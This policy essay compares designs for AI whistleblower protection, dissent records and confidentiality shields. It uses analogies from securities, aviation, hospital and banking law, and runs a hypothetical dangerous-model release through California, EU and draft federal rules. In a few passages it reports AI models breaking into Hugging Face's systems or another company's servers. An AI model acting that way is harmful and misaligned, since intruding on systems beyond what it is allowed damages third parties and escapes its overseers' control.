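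The whistleblower programme of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) is the best-known model for this kind of reporting. Congress created it in 2010, after the financial crisis. It lets whistleblowers report anonymously through a lawyer and pays them 10 to 30 percent of the penalties that result from their information, provided the penalties exceed one million dollars. Beri and Baker cite an SEC figure of more than 4 billion dollars in penalties recovered through the programme between 2010 and 2023. The figure doesn't show how much of the wrongdoing the SEC would have found without the programme.

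Berger and Lee (2022) tested whether the programme deterred fraud by comparing companies that the 2010 law newly exposed to whistleblower rewards with companies that already faced similar state laws. Accounting fraud became roughly 12 to 22 percent less likely in the newly exposed group, relative to the others. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) found that employees revealed 41 percent of large American corporate frauds in health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, but only 14 percent in other industries. Health care differs from other industries in many ways, so the rewards may not explain the whole gap.

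Rewards also attract useless reports. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 fiscal year and gave awards to 47 people. More than 14,000 of those tips came from two individuals, which makes the ratio of tips to awards look worse than it is. Even so, Beri and Baker cite a complaint that only 30 to 50 employees sift the tips. They argue that false tips do little harm if officials reliably reject them, and that the benefits of rewards seem to outweigh the drawbacks. A review they cite found conflicting experimental evidence on whether money displaces moral motives. Such motives were present in at least 87 percent of Beri and Baker's own cases.

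A reward based on penalties would work badly under SB 53. The law caps the penalty for a single violation at one million dollars, just short of the SEC's threshold for paying a reward. Without that threshold, a whistleblower would get between 100,000 and 300,000 dollars from the maximum penalty, far less than the equity Kokotajlo risked. An employee who reported a lawful danger, or whose tip stopped a dangerous launch before anyone broke the law, would get nothing because there would be no penalty to share. A fund that replaced lost salary and equity would suit such cases better. Under the European rules, by contrast, 10 percent of a 600-million-euro fine would be 60 million euros, which is probably more than anyone would need as an incentive to report.

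S. 1792 offers no rewards. National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* points out that AI employees may still be able to use the securities programme when their company breaks securities law, for example by misleading investors about its technology. The SEC also punishes companies for agreements that impede reports to it. Sayidali and colleagues report a record number of such cases in the 2024 fiscal year, including one with an $18 million penalty. They want a similar rule in the federal AI bills. As written, those bills would void a gagging clause only after someone had spoken out. California already forbids developers from writing such clauses for covered employees.

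### When only five people know the finding

The European inbox can hide a reporter's name, but the contents of the report may still identify them. Suppose only five people know that the filter let through 11 of 220 requests, one of them wrote the dissent record, and the AI Office asks the company for exactly those results. If management thinks the dissenter is ten times as likely to have reported as each of the other four, it will put the chance that the dissenter did it at 10 in 14, or about 71 percent. That would prove little in court, but a manager could still act on the suspicion when dividing up bonuses.

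Reality Winner, one of the four people in Beri and Baker's sample who sought anonymity, was identified through printing and email records. In 2017 Winner, a contractor for the National Security Agency, sent a classified report to the news site The Intercept. Investigators found that six people had printed the report and that only Winner had exchanged emails with the site from a work computer. Winner's leak was a crime and a tester's report to the Attorney General would be lawful, but an AI company can search its logs in the same way. LawAI expects that companies could often identify people who use their internal channels, especially if only a small group has access.

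Legislators could forbid companies from trying to identify people who report anonymously. In 2016 Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, tried to find out who had written anonymous letters about a senior recruit. British regulators fined Staley about 642,000 pounds in 2018, and New York's Department of Financial Services fined the bank 15 million dollars. New York's new AI oversight office will be part of that department.

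Companies can strengthen anonymity by letting more people read the finding. If 200 employees had seen a redacted version of entry 041, the same ten-to-one suspicion would put the chance that its author was the reporter at 10 in 209, or about 5 percent. OpenAI already does this in part by letting employees request summaries. The dangerous biological details would have to stay with the original five readers, and the reporter would have to omit them, since mentioning them would narrow the suspects to those five again.

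Anonymity can also make it harder to use the legal protections. An employee who sues over retaliation normally has to show that the employer knew or suspected who made the report, which is difficult if the employee successfully stayed anonymous before losing the job. Beri and Baker suggest that some whistleblowers go public partly for protection, because retaliation is then easier to see. Employees could instead report through a lawyer, as the SEC allows, and have the lawyer keep dated proof of who sent the report. They could then stay anonymous unless the company guessed who they were, in which case they could still prove when they reported and what they said.

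## How the designs strengthen or weaken one another

A lawyer can prove when an anonymous tester sent a report, but not that the report is true. A dissent record can supply much of that proof. A tester who can point the AI Office to entry 041 in the record doesn't have to copy files. Copying them would leave traces in the company's logs and give management a defensible reason to fire the tester. If the company had sent the entry's hash to an auditor when the entry closed, the Office could also check that nobody had rewritten it since.

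The record depends on the tip just as much, because an entry that no outsider knows about can stay in the company's files until the retention period ends.

Whistleblower protection can also lead a company to share more information internally. Under SB 53, a frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to OES within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Employees who think the company has missed a deadline can tell the Attorney General. LawAI points out that this gives the company a reason to tell its staff when it has filed a report, so that nobody goes to the state needlessly. More people then know about the incident, which makes it harder to guess who reported it.

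Publishing notices of overruled findings helps people who sue, because a notice would give a victim's family something specific to allege before discovery begins. The notice could also help the company against some plaintiffs. A hospital that bought the model after reading the notice would have trouble arguing that nobody had warned it. People killed in an attack never agreed to take the risk, so the notice should weaken their families' claims much less.

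Lawsuits can in turn make up for a regulator's weak powers. The Institute for Security and Technology describes a proposed federal framework in which the government evaluates each model before release but cannot block it. If the evaluators miss their deadline, the developer may release the model anyway. The institute sees liability for severe harm, with no blanket safe harbour, as the backstop for the framework's other duties. An official's letter asking why nobody had tested the account checks would not stop the launch, but it could be damaging evidence in a later lawsuit.

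### When exposure makes a record bland

Meta's dealings with its researchers suggest that companies facing lawsuits may write less or let lawyers edit what staff write. A record can also survive but be too vague for an outsider to use. With enough legal review, entry 041 might read, "The team identified residual risk in the area of biological misuse and noted that additional time could be beneficial." This is true, but it omits the failure rate and the untested account checks. In the leverage model, such editing leaves *r*, the chance that a record exists, unchanged but lowers *a*, the chance that someone who sees the record acts on it, because the reader can't tell what to do.

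Banking offers some evidence that publishing records can increase leverage even as it makes the records blander. A 1989 law made American bank regulators publish their formal enforcement orders. In a 2022 study, Kleymenova and Tomy found that regulators then issued more orders and intervened sooner, but that the orders also became more complex and contained more boilerplate. Officials wrote these orders, and company staff have more to fear from publicity, so this is only indirect evidence about safety teams. It does suggest that the added leverage can justify a somewhat duller record.

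The usual proposal for avoiding that drawback is a confidentiality shield, which lets a regulator see a record but bars its use in lawsuits and its release to the public. SB 53 provides about half of this protection, because it exempts companies' reports from the public records law, which keeps journalists from getting them from the state, but doesn't stop a plaintiff from demanding the underlying documents from the company. American law has fuller shields in aviation and medicine, and a narrower rule in banking.

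### Pilots who report their own mistakes

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Its crew had misunderstood when they could descend. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

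The FAA responded with a national reporting programme. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which has no such power, took over the reports in 1976 as the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others describe an incident, and NASA removes their names before sharing the report. It also sends them a dated slip as proof of filing.

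The FAA may not use these reports to punish anyone. It can still record a violation it learns of from another source, but it waives the penalty if the reporter filed within ten days, acted inadvertently and has had no violation in the previous five years. The programme does not cover accidents or crimes.

The system now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, but its effect on safety is hard to measure. NASA cautions that voluntary reports cannot show how often a type of incident happens, and flying became safer over the same decades for many other reasons.

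A 2001 change in Danish law comes closer to an experiment on reporting. It gave air traffic controllers confidentiality and protection from punishment for most incidents they reported, and exempted the reports from freedom of information requests. According to Peter Nørbjerg, who worked for the country's air traffic service, controllers filed 15 reports in the year before the change and 980 in the year after. The law also required controllers to report incidents, and many of the new reports probably concerned minor events, but such a large increase is hard to explain unless fear of punishment had discouraged reporting.

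Aviation's leniency for pilots who report their own mistakes is a poor fit, though, for cases where an executive overrules a safety finding. The tester in the pathogen case reports someone else's decision. The chief executive would not qualify for leniency under aviation's terms, having read the memo and launched on purpose. The arrangement would suit an engineer who had accidentally left a monitoring tool switched off.

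Congress is already considering something similar for AI. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, an essay from July 2026, describes H.R. 9363, which a House committee approved 29 to 0. The bill would let AI companies voluntarily share information with a federal centre that could not use it to regulate them. The essay also identifies a drafting flaw. The whole section, including its confidentiality protections, would expire after five years, so old disclosures could become public, and few companies would write candidly knowing that.

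Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* reports that the revised FRONTIER Act would add civil penalties for near misses. If the penalties apply to the near miss itself, and not just to failing to report it, companies would instead have a reason to keep quiet about the kind of event that aviation safety programs try hardest to learn about.

### Hospitals and the limits of secrecy

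The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 gives hospitals much stronger protection. A hospital can collect reports about errors and send them to a patient safety organisation, an outside body that analyses them. Courts and the public normally cannot obtain this material, and the hospital may not punish an employee for reporting in good faith.

The shield does not cover a patient's medical record or other information that exists separately from this reporting system. A family whose relative received ten times the right dose can still get the chart that records the dose, but usually not the analysis in which nurses say they had complained about the dosing pump for months.

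Federal inspectors reported in 2019 that 59 percent of the general hospitals they studied worked with a patient safety organisation. Of those, 80 percent believed that the feedback had helped to prevent later events. These are the hospitals' own opinions of a service they had chosen, so they are weak evidence about actual harm. The same inspectors found that 27 percent of Medicare patients discharged in October 2008, shortly before the shield's detailed rules took effect, had suffered harm in hospital. Using somewhat different methods, they found a rate of 25 percent for October 2018. The shield may have prevented a higher rate, but there is no sign of a large improvement.

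Fear of lawsuits may also explain less of the underreporting than hospitals' lawyers suppose. In the 2008 sample, hospitals' incident systems had captured only 14 percent of the harmful events, and staff had not considered 62 percent of all events reportable. A clear rule on which disagreements go into a dissent record would help with that, but a shield would not.

The hospital law raises a further problem for a mandatory dissent record. In 2004, Florida's voters gave patients a constitutional right to see records of medical errors. A hospital tried to withhold some under the federal shield, but the state's Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that the shield did not cover reports that state law required the hospital to keep. If an AI law copied the hospital shield unchanged, making dissent records mandatory could remove their protection. Legislators would have to specify which rule takes precedence.

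### Bank examiners and privileged documents

A company that voluntarily gives a privileged document to one outsider can lose the privilege against everyone. The telecommunications company Qwest gave federal investigators more than 220,000 pages of protected material, and in 2006 a federal appeals court refused to let it withhold the same pages from shareholders who were suing it.

Congress changed the rule for banks that year. A bank can now give a privileged document to a bank regulator without losing the privilege against anyone else, and the regulator can use what it reads. The rule doesn't create a new privilege, so a plaintiff who could have demanded a business memo before the examiner saw it can still demand it afterwards.

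No good study seems to have isolated the rule's effect on banks' candour or safety. Any effect would be hard to find, because regulators had long claimed a right to see privileged documents.

The banking rule would help protect the legal advice that often accompanies the tester's memo. The memo itself isn't privileged, so the rule would neither hide it nor encourage anyone to write it. A company that volunteers its lawyers' opinion in one of the AI Office's informal dialogues could later face the argument in an American court that it has waived the privilege. The banking law expressly covers foreign bank regulators, and a similar clause for AI regulators would remove one excuse for withholding documents, with little harm to victims.

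### What injured people would lose

In 1996, Clementina Guillen-Alejandre died in a crash at a junction in Pierce County, Washington. The county had already asked for federal money to make the junction safer. The government turned down the first request and approved a second three weeks after her death. When the family sued, the county refused to hand over accident records, relying on a federal law that keeps such information out of court if an agency collected it to identify dangerous roads.

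The US Supreme Court upheld the law in 2003, reasoning that without protection, local governments would be reluctant to collect the information that federal road safety programmes needed. It read the shield narrowly, so accident reports written for ordinary police work remained available from the police. Even so, a family in this position may be unable to show how well officials understood the danger that killed their relative.

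The loss would be worse in the pathogen case, because the memo is the family's best evidence of what management knew. A company could also abuse a broad shield by sending every embarrassing paper to the regulator and then declaring it confidential. This risk of abuse is the strongest reason to protect only the regulator's copy, and perhaps the early doubts staff wrote down during testing, but never the test results, the final recommendation or management's reply.

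A confidential reporting requirement could also leave the public knowing less, because a company that has already filed a report may feel less need to publish one. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet* applies the June discussion draft of the Great American AI Act to the Hugging Face break-in. The draft would have required a confidential report to the government within 15 days. OpenAI voluntarily published an account, so the public learned more than it would have from the draft's requirements alone.

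Combining a shield with publication creates a legal risk. The same essay points out that the draft didn't say what would happen if a court struck down part of it. Courts usually keep the rest in such cases. Suppose a law shielded dissent records from lawsuits and, in exchange, required a short public notice of each overruled finding. If a court struck down the notice requirement as compelled speech, the shield would probably survive, so the records would stay protected and the public would get no notice in return. One sentence making the two provisions stand or fall together would prevent this.

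### One dangerous model under three sets of rules

In a more severe version of the pathogen memo scenario, a safety team finds that a model gives serious help with making a biological weapon and advises against any release. Management disagrees and releases the model in California and Europe seven days later.

As LawAI notes, SB 53 does not require companies to report a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk to OES, so the company doesn't have to tell California about the finding. It has to report incidents, but here there is no incident until somebody gets hurt. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues want California to ensure the government receives enough information on serious incidents, but better incident reporting would still come too late for this team. The state's best chance of learning about the finding is a call from a covered employee. The Attorney General could then check whether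 the company made a false statement or broke a promise, and a finding this serious may well cross a threshold in the company's own framework.

In Europe, if the company follows the Code of Practice, it would normally have given the AI Office its reasons for accepting the risk by the time of release. A whistleblower could alert the Office during the seven days, but no European rule requires the company to wait for the Office's approval.

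Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released the draft text of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes government evaluators who would work inside AI companies and test models before internal or external deployment. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The evaluators might therefore discover the weapon problem in their own tests, even if nobody had written a memo.

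| Rules | Who learns of the danger | When | What they could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | The Attorney General, if an employee reports it | Any time after the finding | Ask questions and investigate a legal violation, but not block the release |
| California | The public, from the company's own risk summary | On release, day 7 | Criticise the company or avoid the model |
| California | OES, from an incident report | Within 15 days of discovering harm, or 24 hours if more is imminent | Review the report, with little power over the company |
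| EU | The AI Office, if an employee reports it | Any time after the finding | Start a dialogue or request documents |
| EU | The AI Office, from the company's model report | Normally by day 7 | Request the memo, test the model and later seek its withdrawal |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators inside the company | Before release, and before internal use | Give the Commerce Secretary grounds to block the model |
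| Existing American injury law | Victims' families | After an attack | Sue and demand the memo |

The draft has a serious timing problem. Hashim and colleagues report that the Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If the bill became law in March 2027, the evaluators might not be in place until September 2028.

During those 18 months, the federal power would depend on someone telling the Secretary about the danger. California's law already protects a covered employee who reports a catastrophic risk to a federal authority, and the draft leaves stronger state laws in place. The two laws would therefore be much more effective together than alone, because the state would protect the tester who reports the danger and the federal government could stop the release.

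Nobody yet knows how much evidence an emergency order would need. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) refers to models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Bureau of AI, writing before the draft text appeared, objected that this standard relies on judgement rather than measurement. A precise dissent record would make the judgement easier, since an official could act far more confidently on "11 of 220 requests got through" than on a rumour that the safety team was unhappy.

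The draft's liability rule may also fit this case poorly. Hashim and colleagues describe it as covering unintended actions that models take against third parties. That clearly includes a model breaking into another company's servers, but it might not include a model answering an attacker's questions, in which case the victims could have to rely on ordinary negligence law.

### Two designs with the same expected cost

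Invented numbers show how differently two designs can work even when they create the same leverage. Launching early is again worth 40 million dollars.

With court exposure alone, the staff write cautiously and most victims never find the record, but a jury can award large damages. The expected cost to the company is 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5 × $1 billion = $60 million. With a shield and regulator access, the staff write more freely and an official is more likely to read what they write, but the official often does nothing and the penalty is smaller. The expected cost is again $60 million (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3 × $500 million). Management should choose the delay in both cases.

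| Change | Court exposure alone | Shielded regulator access |
|---|---|---|
| None | $60 million | $60 million |
| A duty to keep dissent records raises the courts' *r* from 0.4 to 0.8 | $120 million | $60 million |
| A duty to answer each dissent raises the regulator's *a* from 0.3 to 0.6 | $60 million | $120 million |
| The company can pay no more than $200 million | $12 million | $24 million |
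| Management discounts future costs by 10 percent a year | $37 million | $59 million |

The second row is optimistic. If lawyers made the compulsory records so vague that the chance of action halved, the figure for courts would fall back to 60 million. Under the shield, a regulator already has a good chance of seeing a candid record, but it is unlikely to act. Giving it a deadline to reply would therefore be more useful than spending money on more disclosure to it.

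In the last row, a lawsuit takes five years and a regulator takes three months. The memo, the jury and the damages are unchanged, but the delay brings the expected cost of a lawsuit below the 40 million that management gains by launching, so the company launches.

A legislature could instead let both the courts and the regulator use the same record. If fear of lawsuits kept *r* at 0.4, the courts would contribute 60 million and the regulator 30 million, for a total of 90 million, compared with 60 million under the shield. On these figures, a shield increases leverage only if exposure to lawsuits would cut the chance of a written record by more than two thirds, from 0.8 to below about 0.27. There is too little evidence on how far companies cut back their records to say whether that happens, so it would be rash to take documents away from victims on the assumption that it does.

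### Whether anyone can act before the release

The company in this case needs seven days to go from finding to launch. Outsiders have so far acted much more slowly. OpenAI confirmed in the third week of July 2026 that its models had broken into Hugging Face, and California's Attorney General served a subpoena about ten weeks later. The states' case against Meta took almost three years to settle.

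Even a fairly fast regulator could act only after the launch. Suppose the AI Office reads the model report within two weeks of release, gets the memo two weeks after that and spends four weeks testing the model before the company withdraws it. The model has then been available for eight weeks, including to attackers. If the early launch earns its 40 million evenly over the 13 weeks of the proposed delay, the company has made about 25 million. For a model whose weights are public, withdrawal achieves almost nothing, because other people already have copies.

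The size of the penalty hardly matters when a regulator can order a stop before release, because blocking the launch on day six removes the whole 40 million without a fine.

A waiting period like the one in merger law could create the necessary time. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, companies planning a large merger must notify the US government and then usually wait 30 days. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet* suggests a similar wait before a company releases model weights. Legislators could also require a wait before any release that management approves against a written safety recommendation, so that an official with ten working days to answer the dissent would finish before the launch.

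Staff could delay a launch for 30 days by filing an objection, and each delay would cost the company in this example about 13 million dollars, whether or not the official found anything wrong. Managers would also have a new reason to discourage written objections. A lawmaker could reduce both problems by letting the regulator end the wait early when the finding looks weak, and by requiring the testers to sign a statement before every major release, so that a company could not avoid the wait by persuading them to write nothing.
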